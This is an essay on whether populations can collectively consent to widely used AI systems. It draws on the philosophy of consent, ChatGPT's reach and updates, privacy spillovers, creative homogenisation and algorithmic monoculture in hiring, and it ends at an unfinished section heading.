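# Collective consent to AI systems, and how populations come to understand them

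## What consent does, and what changes when one system serves many people

Collective consent to AI systems is the idea that a whole population, and not only its individual members, might permit or refuse the deployment of an AI system that affects them all. The idea matters because one company can now train a model, decide how it will behave and offer it over the internet to hundreds of millions of people. A single decision about the model's behaviour then affects all of them, along with many people who never use it. In medicine and research, the usual way to make an intrusion into someone's life acceptable is to ask that person first. When an AI system affects so many people, it is much less clear whom to ask, or what they would need to know for their answer to count as consent.

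Consent here means an act by which someone makes permissible what would otherwise wrong them. Without consent, a surgeon who cuts someone open commits a grave assault, and a neighbour who enters a flat to water the plants is trespassing. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) uses both cases to explain why people have the power to consent: without it, they could get such help only from people who wronged them by giving it. Philosophers call consent a normative power because the person who holds it can directly change other people's duties. *Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) describes this effect as a release from duties.

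Consent removes only the wrong of violating the consenting person's right. If a friend lends you a car to catch a flight, taking it no longer violates the friend's right, but as Renzo points out, it may still be wrong, for example because the trip is trivial and the friend's family needs the car. Consent also matters only where there was a duty to begin with. A patient on an organ waiting list may depend on the next available organ for her life, yet she has no right to it ahead of the people in front of her, and the hospital does not need her permission to give it to them. Being heavily affected by a decision is therefore not enough to give someone a veto over it. Anyone who holds that a company needs consent to change an AI system has to explain whom the company would wrong by acting without it, and how. That is easy to explain for software that reads private mail, but much harder for a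 chatbot whose answers get shorter.

### When consent is valid

Not every "yes" has this effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* uses the phrase as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and competent. A patient is fully informed when the doctor has disclosed the information relevant to the decision and she has understood it. Her consent is voluntary when nobody, whether the surgeon or anyone else, has forced it out of her. If a family bullies a relative into giving up a kidney, there are strong reasons against removing it, even if the relative has signed a consent form. A patient is competent when she has the capacity to make the decision. When she lacks it, other rules apply, such as deferring to a proxy or to a directive she wrote earlier.

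Consent also has a scope, because a person consents to an act under a certain description. A man who agrees to a physician's touching him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for some other purpose. Similarly, a neighbour allowed in to water the plants has no permission to go through the desk. Consent can also be withdrawn. If a patient says yes several times and then changes her mind, the doctor may not proceed based on her earlier answers.

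Philosophers disagree about how much understanding the first condition requires. Some hold that a doctor has done enough by giving a fair and simple explanation that the patient could follow if she tried, even if she doesn't try. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the common view that a doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk ought to explain it again, even if the first explanation was excellent. This disagreement matters for AI companies, which publish a lot of documentation about their products. If the opportunity to understand is enough, publishing that documentation may fulfill most of a company's duty to inform, but if people must actually understand, the company would have to find out whether they do.

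A refusal does not have to be as well informed as consent. If a competent adult turns down a safe and useful operation because he has a medical fact wrong, and there is no time to correct him, medical practice still forbids staff to operate on him by force. If he had been equally misinformed when agreeing to an operation, his consent would not have been valid.

### A state of mind or a communicated act

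Philosophers also disagree about what a person must do to consent. On the mental-state view, you consent when you waive your claim in your own mind, and telling the other person only reports that change. On the behavioural view, you need that state of mind and must also communicate it, or at least try to. Renzo reports that Tom Dougherty compared consent to promising, which requires communication, while Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan compared it to abandoning property, which on their view does not. Renzo finds both comparisons circular, since each side picks an analogy that assumes its answer.

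Renzo starts instead from the purpose of the power to consent, which he takes to be control over one's own life. That counts against the strictest behavioural view, which requires the other person to understand the message, because your permission would then fail whenever your email landed in a spam folder. The weaker version, which requires only an attempt to communicate, has a better argument behind it. Victor Tadros argues that duties exist to constrain how people deliberate, that to consent is to intend to lift such a constraint, and that nobody can intend this without trying to let the other person know. Renzo answers with the example of a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son takes money from his car. The father cannot reach him and does not want him to be a thief, so he silently permits the taking. If that counts as consent, consent does not require an attempt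 to communicate. Renzo admits that the case is unusual and that many readers will see it as forgiveness rather than consent.

He takes a position between the two. He argues that full consent requires the giver to have the right state of mind and the receiver to be sensitive to it. If the receiver is not, the consent is defective. It still changes the receiver's duty, but he still owes something, perhaps an apology or an explanation. This is because consent also protects the receiver, who has an interest in knowing which actions would not be wrong.

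For software, the two main views of consent differ less in practice than in theory. On both, as Renzo states them, someone who taps "I agree" to clear a box from the screen, with no thought of waiving anything, has not consented. A company can see the tap but not what the user was thinking, so the tap is evidence of consent, and its strength depends on what the user took it to mean. If Renzo's account applies to firms as well as individuals, a company that never cared whether its users thought they were waiving anything would owe them something even if, by luck, they did think so.

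### What consent is not

People often treat liking something, or putting up with it, as consent. But a patient can consent to an operation she dreads, and a householder can be delighted that someone watered the plants, even though that person entered the house without permission. A tenant whose landlord walks in unannounced every month may have stopped complaining without ever having given permission. Liking and tolerance are tempting substitutes for consent because they are easy to measure at scale, through satisfaction surveys and return visits.

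Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to, or could rationally agree to, if asked. Kant's idea of respect for persons is closer to this than modern medical ethics, which requires actual consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he linked respect with treating people only in ways to which they *could* consent, whether or not they had. The entry also discusses reliable algorithms that predict which patients will later be glad of a treatment they now refuse. Under the prevailing rules, even a good prediction would not authorise the treatment. Similarly, if a company can forecast, perhaps quite accurately, that its users will come to prefer a new version of its product, the forecast is a reason to offer that version but does not waive anyone's claim.

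Political legitimacy is different again, because it is the right to decide for others, including those who disagree. A parliament may set a speed limit that binds a driver who voted against it, without her consent. Plato treated the two domains alike. He argued that just as a sick man goes to the physician, whoever wants good government should go to the person able to govern. A standard defence of democracy against this argument uses the Condorcet jury theorem, a result in probability theory. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better of two options, their majority picks it about 98 per cent of the time, and the figure rises as more voters join. But the theorem cannot justify a patient's veto, since she is one non-expert facing a hospital full of experts. She has a veto because the decision is about her body, not because she is likely to be right.

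The two traditions therefore differ on how to decide. A matter that belongs to one person needs that person's consent, and a refusal should stand, while a matter that belongs to everyone needs a fair procedure whose result binds even those who lose. *The Routledge Handbook of the Ethics of Consent*, edited by Andreas Müller and Peter Schaber, covers group consent in a separate chapter from hypothetical consent and authority. Decisions about widely used AI systems are awkward because they have features of both individual and collective matters.

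### One system, many people

A *shared system* is one AI model or product that many people use at once and whose behaviour a provider sets centrally. The model computes its replies from its weights, which are numbers fixed in training, and the provider runs copies of the same weights for different users. The provider usually adds written instructions, which the model receives before anything the user types and which steer its tone, refusals and use of tools. Together, the weights and instructions produce the default, which is the behaviour every user gets unless they change a setting. The provider can replace any of this for everyone through an update.

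OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe one such update. On 7 October 2026 the company began rolling out GPT-6 in ChatGPT worldwide, first to most paying customers and from the next day to users of the Free plan and the cheaper Go plan. With the new model, ChatGPT could choose whether to answer in plain text, in diagrams or with interactive tools. "One system" is a simplification, because most paying plans received GPT-6 Sol, the Free and Go plans received GPT-6 Luna, and administrators at companies with an Enterprise contract could hold the release back. "A small family of models under one management" is more accurate, but the point about reach largely holds, since each model still serves a very large number of people.

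Defaults can also change quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run continuously and act without waiting for a prompt. They were a trial feature for Enterprise customers, off by default. By early December, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), they were on by default in Enterprise workspaces. This new starting position did not require anyone in those workspaces to change their mind.

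Three parties have a stake in such decisions. The *provider* is the company that sets the system's behaviour and, like the surgeon or the neighbour, needs permission. *Users* are the people who operate the product, by choice or because an employer supplies it. *Affected non-users* do not use the system but bear some of its effects. A dot that watches its owner's inbox also handles messages from people who may never have opened ChatGPT. OpenAI's Meetings plugin takes notes in meetings, so it processes everyone's words on one participant's instruction. Users can at least click to agree, however little that may mean, but affected non-users have no such option, which is one reason why even perfect agreement among users would not fully settle the question of consent.

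The number of people who use ChatGPT each week is still growing. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, gives the latest first-hand figure, "our collective 1.2B weekly users". This seems to count ChatGPT users alone. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said on stage that day that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. Mediasat, citing Business Insider's account of a briefing on 2 December, gives a newer second-hand figure of more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom over 100 million pay. Taken at face value, these company counts mean that roughly one in seven people alive use ChatGPT each week, and about one user in twelve pays.

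A surgeon gets consent from the patient who will have the operation, but an AI system can gain many more users after its existing users have consented. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists OpenAI's earlier disclosures, which rise from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to more than 900 million in February 2026. The steepest increase came later, when ChatGPT gained about 200 million weekly users in two months, according to an OpenAI product lead cited in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. If OpenAI had somehow obtained the agreement of every weekly user in July 2026, by late September ChatGPT would have had about 200 million more users than OpenAI had asked.

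Scale therefore raises two questions that ethicists seldom have to consider together in ordinary cases of consent. Who, if anyone, can permit a decision that affects everyone at once? What would they have to understand about the system for their permission to be worth having?

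## Why the agreement of each user is not enough

There are three main arguments against the simplest view of consent to a shared system, which is that the company needs only the agreement of the people who use it, and anyone who objects can stay away. The first is that users do not know enough, or cannot refuse freely enough, for their acceptance to be valid. The second is that a default is a single decision for everybody, which separate choices cannot make. The third is that some effects fall on people who never chose the system, or appear only when very many people use it. Better information for users would answer only the first argument.

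### What users know, and whether they can refuse

The argument about the quality of consent has two premises: consent is valid only if it is informed and voluntary, and most people who accept the terms of an online service neither understand them nor have much of an alternative. If both are true, most of these people have not given valid consent.

The evidence about what people understand comes mainly from consent notices, the banners websites use to ask permission to collect data. Companies usually rely on this practice, known as notice and consent, to obtain consent under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on it. Few users pay close attention to the notices, which are long and full of legal terms. Some designs trick people into accepting, and the number of requests wears users down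 until they click without thinking. The notices also appear to people who may be unable to consent, such as young children or readers who do not know the language. The review gives few figures and promotes an alternative (assemblies chosen by lot that would consent for a population), but it draws on several studies with similar findings.

In *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent* (2020), Lovato, Allard and colleagues argue that terms of service fail every condition of valid consent. Users lack the technical and legal knowledge to understand them, and they agree out of habit rather than intention. The wording is so broad that it authorises almost anything. Refusing is also hard, because much of people's social life happens on these platforms and users cannot negotiate the terms. Germany's competition authority took a similar view in 2019, ruling that Facebook had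 abused its dominance by requiring users to accept data collection from other websites and apps in order to have an account.

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) argues that generative AI adds further difficulties. It describes a voice actor who lets a company train a speech model on her recordings to narrate audiobooks. The same model could later produce a political endorsement or hate speech in her voice, and nobody could have listed all such outputs when she signed. She also cannot fully withdraw her consent, because her recordings have already shaped the model's weights, and removing their influence may mean retraining it. Finally, consent can limit a person's later choices. For example, a borrower who shares her financial history helps build lending models that a bank may later use to refuse her a loan.

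This argument is about people whose data train a model, and parts of it are weaker for people who use a finished assistant. A user can withdraw by closing the tab, unless the company trains on her conversations, which puts her in much the same position as the voice actor. The problem of unpredictability still applies to users, because a company cannot tell them everything the assistant will write.

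One objection is that this asks too much, because nobody could consent to anything if consent required foreseeing every outcome. No patient foresees everything that might happen under anaesthetic, and someone who lends a friend a car does not know every road the friend will take.

Pistilli and Trevelin mention a more modest standard, which Catherine Flick took from the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill and applied to information technology. On this account, consenting means waiving particular expectations, so a user needs to know which of her normal expectations she is giving up. Companies could meet this standard, but they have sometimes failed to. People who let voice assistants record them to improve the service found out years later that human contractors were listening to the recordings, including intimate conversations recorded by accident. One plain sentence about the contractors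 would have been enough to inform those users, even if they knew nothing about neural networks.

The argument is therefore strong against vague terms, but it does not show that ordinary people cannot consent to using a chatbot. How easily people can refuse also varies. Someone who dislikes one chatbot can usually switch to another, and loses less than someone who leaves the social network where all her friends are. An employee whose firm has switched on an AI agent in her workspace has less choice, and a job applicant screened by an algorithm has almost none.

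### Asking once, or asking someone else

One remedy for too many consent requests is to ask less often. Global Privacy Control is a browser setting that sends a user's preference to every site she visits, so she decides only once. Kyi and colleagues point out that Chrome and Safari do not offer it, that it cannot distinguish between sites she trusts and sites she doesn't, and that she still has to understand what she is choosing. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed because browser makers adopted it half-heartedly and nothing forced websites to obey it. An equivalent for AI assistants might work for a simple choice, such as whether companies may train on a user's conversations, but it is harder to see how a single signal could express her view of a new model she hasn't tried.

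Another remedy is to delegate. Hugging Face's *I Clicked "I Agree", But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025), a plain-language version of Pistilli and Trevelin's argument, suggests data fiduciaries, which are intermediaries with a legal duty to act in people's interests. Each person then needs to know less, because she has to judge only whether to trust the fiduciary. She could also gain bargaining power. The American screen actors' union has already negotiated agreements with two AI voice companies that let its members opt in or out. But a fiduciary can waive only the claims of the people who appointed it, so the arrangement does not cover affected non-users.

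Software could also predict what each user would accept and answer for her. Kyi and colleagues object that the predictions may be wrong and that making them requires a lot of personal data. A more basic problem is that such a prediction is only hypothetical consent unless the user has authorised the software to answer for her, and she could authorise it only within limits that she understood.

### Whether staying counts as agreeing

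Perhaps users consent without clicking anything, by continuing to use the product after the company has announced a change. John Locke argued similarly in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, even if he is only lodging for a week or travelling on the highway. David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume argued that staying no more shows the peasant's consent than remaining on a ship shows that a man accepts the captain's authority, if he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

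Silence can sometimes be consent, and Hume's example doesn't show otherwise. If a tour guide says that the coach will leave an hour early unless someone objects, and then waits, the passengers who heard him and kept quiet have agreed. They knew what their silence would mean, had time to speak, and could have done so without much trouble. The man on the ship had no comparable chance to object.

Users of AI systems fall somewhere between the passengers on the coach and those on the ship. A subscriber who reads that her chatbot is changing, has a month to try it and could easily move to a competitor is close to the coach passengers. Someone who has built her work around one assistant would find it harder to leave, but still could. An employee whose company supplies the assistant may be unable to leave without losing her job. A person who writes to a colleague without knowing that an agent reads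 his inbox is much like Hume's sleeping man, who doesn't know he is aboard. Continued use is therefore some evidence of consent from people who know about a change and can easily avoid it, but a company cannot tell from usage figures how many of its users are in that position.

### One default for everyone

Even if every user understood the terms and could easily leave, individual agreement would not be enough. The provider sets one default for everybody, while each user decides only whether to use the product and which settings to change. Each of those decisions concerns one person, and together they do not amount to a decision about the default for everyone.

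Suppose an assistant gives short answers, which 60 of its 100 users prefer, while the other 40 would like longer ones. All of them would rather have either version than no assistant. The provider switches everyone to long answers, and everyone stays. Everyone would also have stayed if the provider had kept the short answers. Each user accepted the product she was offered, but because all of them would have accepted either default, their acceptance did not decide which one they got.

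When users sign up, they accept that the company may update the product. That consent plausibly extends to later versions with changes a user would expect, such as faster replies or corrected errors. But a person who agreed to use an assistant that answers questions has not obviously agreed to one that acts on her behalf without a prompt. If a clause about updates covered any change, she would not have known what she was agreeing to.

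A more serious objection is that shops often make decisions for all their customers at once. When a bakery changes its recipe, some customers dislike the new bread, but nobody thinks the baker needed their collective consent. This seems right, so an indivisible decision does not need consent just because it is indivisible. A company may owe its users no particular length of answer, just as the baker owes his customers no particular loaf. But some defaults involve things a company does owe people, such as confidentiality or a warning before it removes something they rely on. The argument matters in those cases, because separate acceptances cannot authorise the choice of a default for everyone.

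Personal settings solve part of the problem. Where a behaviour affects only the person who sets it, the 60 people who like short answers can ask for them. But the provider decides which settings exist, and no setting brings back a model that the provider has withdrawn, as ChatGPT users learned when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Many people may never open the settings menu, so the defaults matter. A user's own settings also do little about the effects of other people's settings.

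### A loss that everyone chooses

The remaining argument is that a person's consent can waive only her own claims, while her use of a shared system also affects other people. If some of those effects would wrong those people, the users' consent cannot make the system permissible, however well informed and free it is.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. A system has 1,000 potential users. Each person who uses it gains 5 units and makes each of the other 999 lose 0.01 units, perhaps through a little more spam or slightly duller ideas in circulation. Each person's result depends on how many of the others use the system.

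| Others who use it | Your result if you use it | Your result if you don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 250 | 2.50 | −2.50 |
| 500 | 0.00 | −5.00 |
| 999 | −4.99 | −9.99 |

Using the system leaves each person 5 better off than abstaining, whatever the others do, so all 1,000 people choose to use it. Each then gains 5 but loses 0.01 for each of the 999 other users, a total of 9.99, and ends at minus 4.99. Everyone would have been better off if nobody had used the system, and if asked as a group, all 1,000 would have chosen that over everyone using it, even though each of them individually agreed to use it. A bystander who never had access to the system also loses 0.01 for each user, and ends at minus 10.

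Nobody here is ignorant or coerced. A user who knew all these figures would still do better by using the system. But her agreement covers only her own use. Nobody asks her whether the other 999 should use it, which is the question that matters most to her.

The result depends on the numbers. If we halve the loss to 0.005, each person loses 4.995 in total and ends up 0.005 better off. We would need evidence to tell which version a real system resembles. A loss also doesn't always wrong the person who bears it, as the case of the patient on the organ waiting list showed. The case of the 1,000 users shows that every user can agree and still get a result that everyone would reject. We would need a further argument to establish that somebody had a claim against that result.

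### Data about one person that reveal another

Privacy is the clearest case of such a claim, because people often have a right that others not pry into their lives. Lovato and colleagues describe how this right can depend on other people's choices. A user who lets an app read her contacts also exposes people who never agreed to it. Earlier research they cite estimated that a person's social ties alone, without any of her own data, provide about 95 per cent of the achievable accuracy in predicting her posts and behaviour.

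They propose "distributed consent", in which each person makes her permission depend on the privacy settings of the people she is connected to. This is narrower than collective consent, since nobody consents on behalf of a population. In their model of a social network, users at level 0 share data with all their connections and are open to surveillance by third-party apps. Users at level 1 share with all their connections but block those apps. Users at level 2 share only with people at level 1 or above.

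The researchers simulated this on real, anonymised Facebook friendship networks. They assumed that two-thirds of users stay at level 0, the default, and that the remaining third, who care about privacy, choose between levels 1 and 2. A third party then takes over 1 per cent of the level 0 accounts and can observe or infer the data of anyone up to two steps away. With almost nobody at level 2, this exposes between 90 and 100 per cent of the population. A few people moving to level 2 make little difference, because most of them still have an exposed neighbour. Once roughly one user in five has moved, exposure starts to fall sharply. When the whole privacy-minded third has moved, close to half of all accounts are safe from observation.

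Some of the protected accounts belong to people who did not change their settings. The researchers call this herd privacy, by analogy with the protection that vaccinated people give their neighbours. This protection is limited because a single exposed neighbour can be enough to reveal someone, and most people in the model keep the default settings. When the researchers simulated two linked platforms, stricter settings did not produce a large protected group if users had not coordinated them across both. These results come from a model with assumed preferences and concern social networks rather than chatbots, but they show how little one person's privacy setting can achieve when most other people keep the default.

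The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen gives a more general explanation in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the horizontal relations between that person and others like them. A consent form deals only with the vertical relation, but much of the value of data comes from the horizontal ones, because what a company learns about some people helps it predict and influence others.

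Pistilli and Trevelin retell a well-known story about the American retailer Target. The company learned which products pregnant women tended to buy, including vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products, and then sent baby adverts to a teenage girl before her father knew she was pregnant. Even if every earlier customer had agreed to let Target study her purchases, their agreement would have helped the company discover something about a girl who might have refused. She could not have protected herself by not telling Target she was pregnant, because the company inferred it from her shopping.

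### When many people write with the same assistant

A subtler effect appears only when we compare the work of many users. In the best-known early experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, another could request one story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, and the last could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help. Access to five ideas raised the ratings for novelty by 8.1 per cent and for usefulness, roughly how publishable a story was, by 9 per cent, and the least creative writers gained most.

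The stories also became more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the others in its group, and access to five moved it 0.72 points closer. Stories written without help spanned only about 8 points, so each shift was around a tenth of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which writers do better individually while the group produces a narrower range of stories. The case of the 1,000 users has the same structure, although the experiment did not measure whether readers lost more than writers gained.

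The model in that experiment is now old, and later work has both extended and challenged the finding. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) studied how diversity changes as more of a population adopts the same AI agent. Participants wrote short stories or proposed hypotheses, for example about why the stars might be disappearing one by one. The researchers compared 11 ways of dividing the work between person and machine on eight tasks, with 50 finished pieces for each combination, or 4,400 in all.

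They define diversity as the average difference between two pieces picked at random. If a share *x* of the population uses the agent, both pieces come from people working alone with probability (1 − *x*)², both come from users with probability *x*², and the pair is mixed with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The diversity of the whole is therefore

(1 − *x*)² × *D*(human) + *x*² × *D*(assisted) + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *D*(mixed),

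where each *D* is the average difference within that kind of pair.

Suppose the average difference is 0.60 between two unassisted pieces, 0.30 between two assisted ones and 0.65 in a mixed pair. With no users, diversity is 0.60. When a tenth of the population uses the agent, diversity rises slightly to 0.606, because assisted work is still unusual. It falls to 0.55 when half the population uses the agent and to 0.30 when everyone does. The early users in this example harm nobody and add a little variety, and no particular user causes the later loss.

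In the experiment, diversity generally fell as adoption rose when everyone worked with the same model. It fell fastest when people copied the agent's answer, which also raised quality and saved effort the most. But when the agent only suggested ideas and people did the writing, the hypotheses were more diverse than those of people working alone, and the stories only slightly less so. The researchers simulated adoption by mixing pieces from the different groups rather than observing it, and the participants used structured forms instead of open conversation.

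*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) challenges this line of research. In a widely discussed 2025 paper, Liwei Jiang and colleagues had claimed that different language models converge on similar answers. Their main example was a prompt to write a metaphor involving time, for which they reported just two clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models and found one dominant comparison, the river, and many rarer ones. The river still appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, so they do not deny that the models repeat themselves.

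Their more important criticism is that two answers to the same question will resemble each other to some extent even if they express different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs passed the threshold that Jiang's team had used as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some effect remains, but without comparable answers from humans nobody can say how much of it is specific to AI. The critics conclude that the published evidence does not establish a "hivemind", but they leave open whether one exists. Their criticism is weaker against the two experiments described above, because both included people who worked without AI.

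Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which language models left the core content intact but made the writing more uniform and less complex. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) notes that people tend to match the tone of those they talk to, so reading AI-written messages could change the writing even of people who never use an assistant.

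Homogenisation looks more like a result of giving everyone the same default assistant than an unavoidable effect of AI. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by using story plots from ten AI personas instead of one standard assistant, and the writers' stories stayed as varied as those of people working alone. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found more diversity in most arrangements when the agent drew on five models and a range of personas. Schaeffer and colleagues could raise the diversity of answers just by changing the prompt. But in the experiments with personas, the researchers supplied the variety. A user who wants a good story has little reason to choose an unusual assistant just to keep stories in general varied, while a provider could vary the default for everyone.

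Still, it is doubtful that anyone has a right to a varied literature. Uniform prose may be a real loss without wronging any reader, though the loss of jobs is a different matter.

### When the same model rejects someone everywhere

In hiring, the users of a shared system are employers, and the people with most at stake are applicants, who usually have no say in how an employer screens them. Researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is more accurate for each firm than the alternative. If two firms hire in turn from the same ranking, the second takes the next name on the list and inherits any mistakes in it. If the second firm instead assessed the remaining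 candidates itself, even slightly less accurately, it might notice someone the first had underrated. Each firm does better by choosing the shared ranking, but the two together can end up with worse hires than if they had judged candidates independently.

Applicants are harmed in another way when the same people get bad results from every decision-maker. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) uses the term "outcome homogenisation" for the extent to which this happens, and hypothesises that shared data or models increase it. Tests on large general-purpose models gave mixed results, which depended heavily on how each model had been adapted to its task.

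*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about hiring. It uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The data cover about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The software declined to recommend 41.8 per cent of applications on average, which usually meant that no human would consider them. If those rejections had been random, about 3 per cent of the people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all four, but 10 per cent were. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected from all ten. The paper's own, more careful comparison uses the actual rejection rate of each position, and it also shows that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than chance would produce.

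They then ran the same check on an earlier study, in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms that did not all share a vendor. Total rejection in that study was about as common as would be expected by chance. The contrast makes it more likely that the shared vendor was the cause, but does not prove it, because the two datasets also differ in countries, jobs and stages of hiring.

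In a simulation, however, the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants against 495 of its models, and none of the 939 people with usable results failed all of them. Even the least successful passed 52. An applicant could therefore avoid being rejected everywhere by applying more widely, but to push that risk below 0.1 per cent, she would need to apply to about 25 positions, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

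These models scored games and were not chatbots, but language models may produce a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that screen CVs with language models. Somewhat more applicants got no interviews when the firms all used one company's models, or all used the latest ones, than when they chose models at random.

The best objection comes from Hedden and Raghavan, one of whom proved the earlier result about shared rankings. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if the number of jobs and candidates is fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm. Suppose there are three candidates and two firms that hire one person each. With a single random ranking, a given candidate comes last in two of the six possible orders, so she has a one-in-three chance of ending up without work.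 With two independent rankings, she is left out in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, which is also one in three. An applicant can also come second on every list, and last on none, and still end up without a job.

This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture must leave more people unemployed, but it does not cover everything applicants might complain about. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that different companies shared, so someone who applied to two companies with the same model received one assessment twice, though she could reasonably have thought she was getting two chances. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, although they accept that it can bring practice and confidence. They also argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct, which seems right provided that someone has access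 to the data. In the pymetrics records, selection rates looked acceptable when the researchers pooled all the positions. They had to check each position separately to find that about 11 per cent of those with enough data disadvantaged Black applicants by the standard American test.

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling worry about monoculture concerns learning. They simulated 1,000 people who choose in turn between two options, each taking whichever has done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people drop it and never learn that it is better. This happened more often when everyone shared information than when separate groups learned independently. The same could happen if millions of people asked one assistant for the best restaurant. Each would get a sensible recommendation, and nobody would want to try a restaurant that seemed worse to improve the advice for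 strangers.

### The risks people already live with

A natural objection to the whole argument from effects on others is that ordinary life is full of risks nobody consented to. Someone who drives to work slightly endangers every pedestrian they pass, and a wood stove sends smoke through the neighbours' windows. If each person affected had a veto, nobody could drive or heat a house. Societies manage these risks through speed limits, insurance and rules about smoke. On this view, AI systems also need good regulation, and talk of consent is a distraction.

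Much of this is right. A harm of 0.01 is too small to give anyone a veto over a useful product, and consent should not require a company to ask everyone whose prose might become a little blander. Rules and compensation are usually better tools for minor, widespread harms.

People tolerate ordinary risks partly because of features that shared AI systems often lack. The risks of driving are roughly mutual, since most pedestrians also travel in cars or receive goods by road, but a job applicant imposes no comparable risk on an employer who uses AI to screen her. Drivers also make their mistakes separately, while an error in a shared model can affect everyone it serves. And regulation protects people only where it exists and works. New York City passed a law on hiring algorithms in 2021, but according to research that Bommasani and colleagues cite, it has had limited effect, partly because employers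 can decide whether it applies to them.

Some acts are also wrong without consent, even if general rules allow them. A speed limit sets how fast drivers may pass your house, but it does not allow them to come in. An agent that reads private messages is more like a visitor than a passing car, so a regulator's approval of the product would not replace permission from the people who wrote the messages.

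Where regulation is the right answer, it rests on authority rather than consent. A legislature has that authority because the people it binds can vote. An AI company that sets a default for a billion people has no such mandate, and many of the people it affects live in countries whose governments have no practical control over the company. Anyone who says regulation is enough therefore assumes that some body is entitled to decide for all of them.

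## What it could mean for a group to consent

If a default is a single decision for everyone, perhaps everyone could make it together. People often speak of groups consenting, but when they say that a village agreed to a wind farm, it is unclear who agreed, because a village has no mind. Deplazes-Zemp (2018), in *Group consent*, separates three ideas behind such talk, which lead to different views of who consents, what makes the consent valid and what it permits.

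### Three readings

On the *corporate* reading, the group is an entity that may have moral standing of its own, and the group itself consents. Someone, such as a council or a chief, has to say yes for it. Suppose a company wants to put turbines on a village's common. The village consents when its council agrees, provided that the council follows the village's own rules, understands the plan and is free to refuse. Because the village owns the common, its consent permits the company to build there, but not to lay a cable across a villager's garden.

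Another reading starts from what the group does for its members: they consent together because each has a stake in the group that no other member can sign away. Deplazes-Zemp calls this "collective consent", but that phrase usually covers any consent by or on behalf of a whole population, so "the *membership* reading" is a clearer name. For example, if scientists collect DNA from volunteers in one community, their findings may lead outsiders to discriminate against everyone in it, including people who gave no sample. *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model*, a study of a Yoruba community in Nigeria, gives this risk as a reason to involve the community as well as the volunteers. Such consent is valid if it reflects interests that the members share. It permits risks to those interests, but it does not permit anyone to take blood from a member who refuses.

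The *participatory* reading emphasizes procedure. The people a project affects take part at various stages, so there may be no single moment when they say yes. In the village, they would help decide whether to build the turbines, where to put them, and what to do if they are noisier than the company promised. People who live just outside the village but within earshot could take part too. Their consent is valid if they are involved early enough to change the plan and know enough to do so. A public meeting held after the company has signed the contracts would be too late to count. Valid consent permits the plan they helped to shape, for as long as the company keeps its side of the arrangement.

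The corporate reading requires the most of a group, which must itself be an agent, since only agents can consent. Joseph Kranak, reviewing the Routledge handbook containing the chapter, complains that the chapter deliberately avoids the question of whether a group can consent. Philosophers of group agency have said more about what a group would need in order to consent.

### How a group becomes able to commit itself

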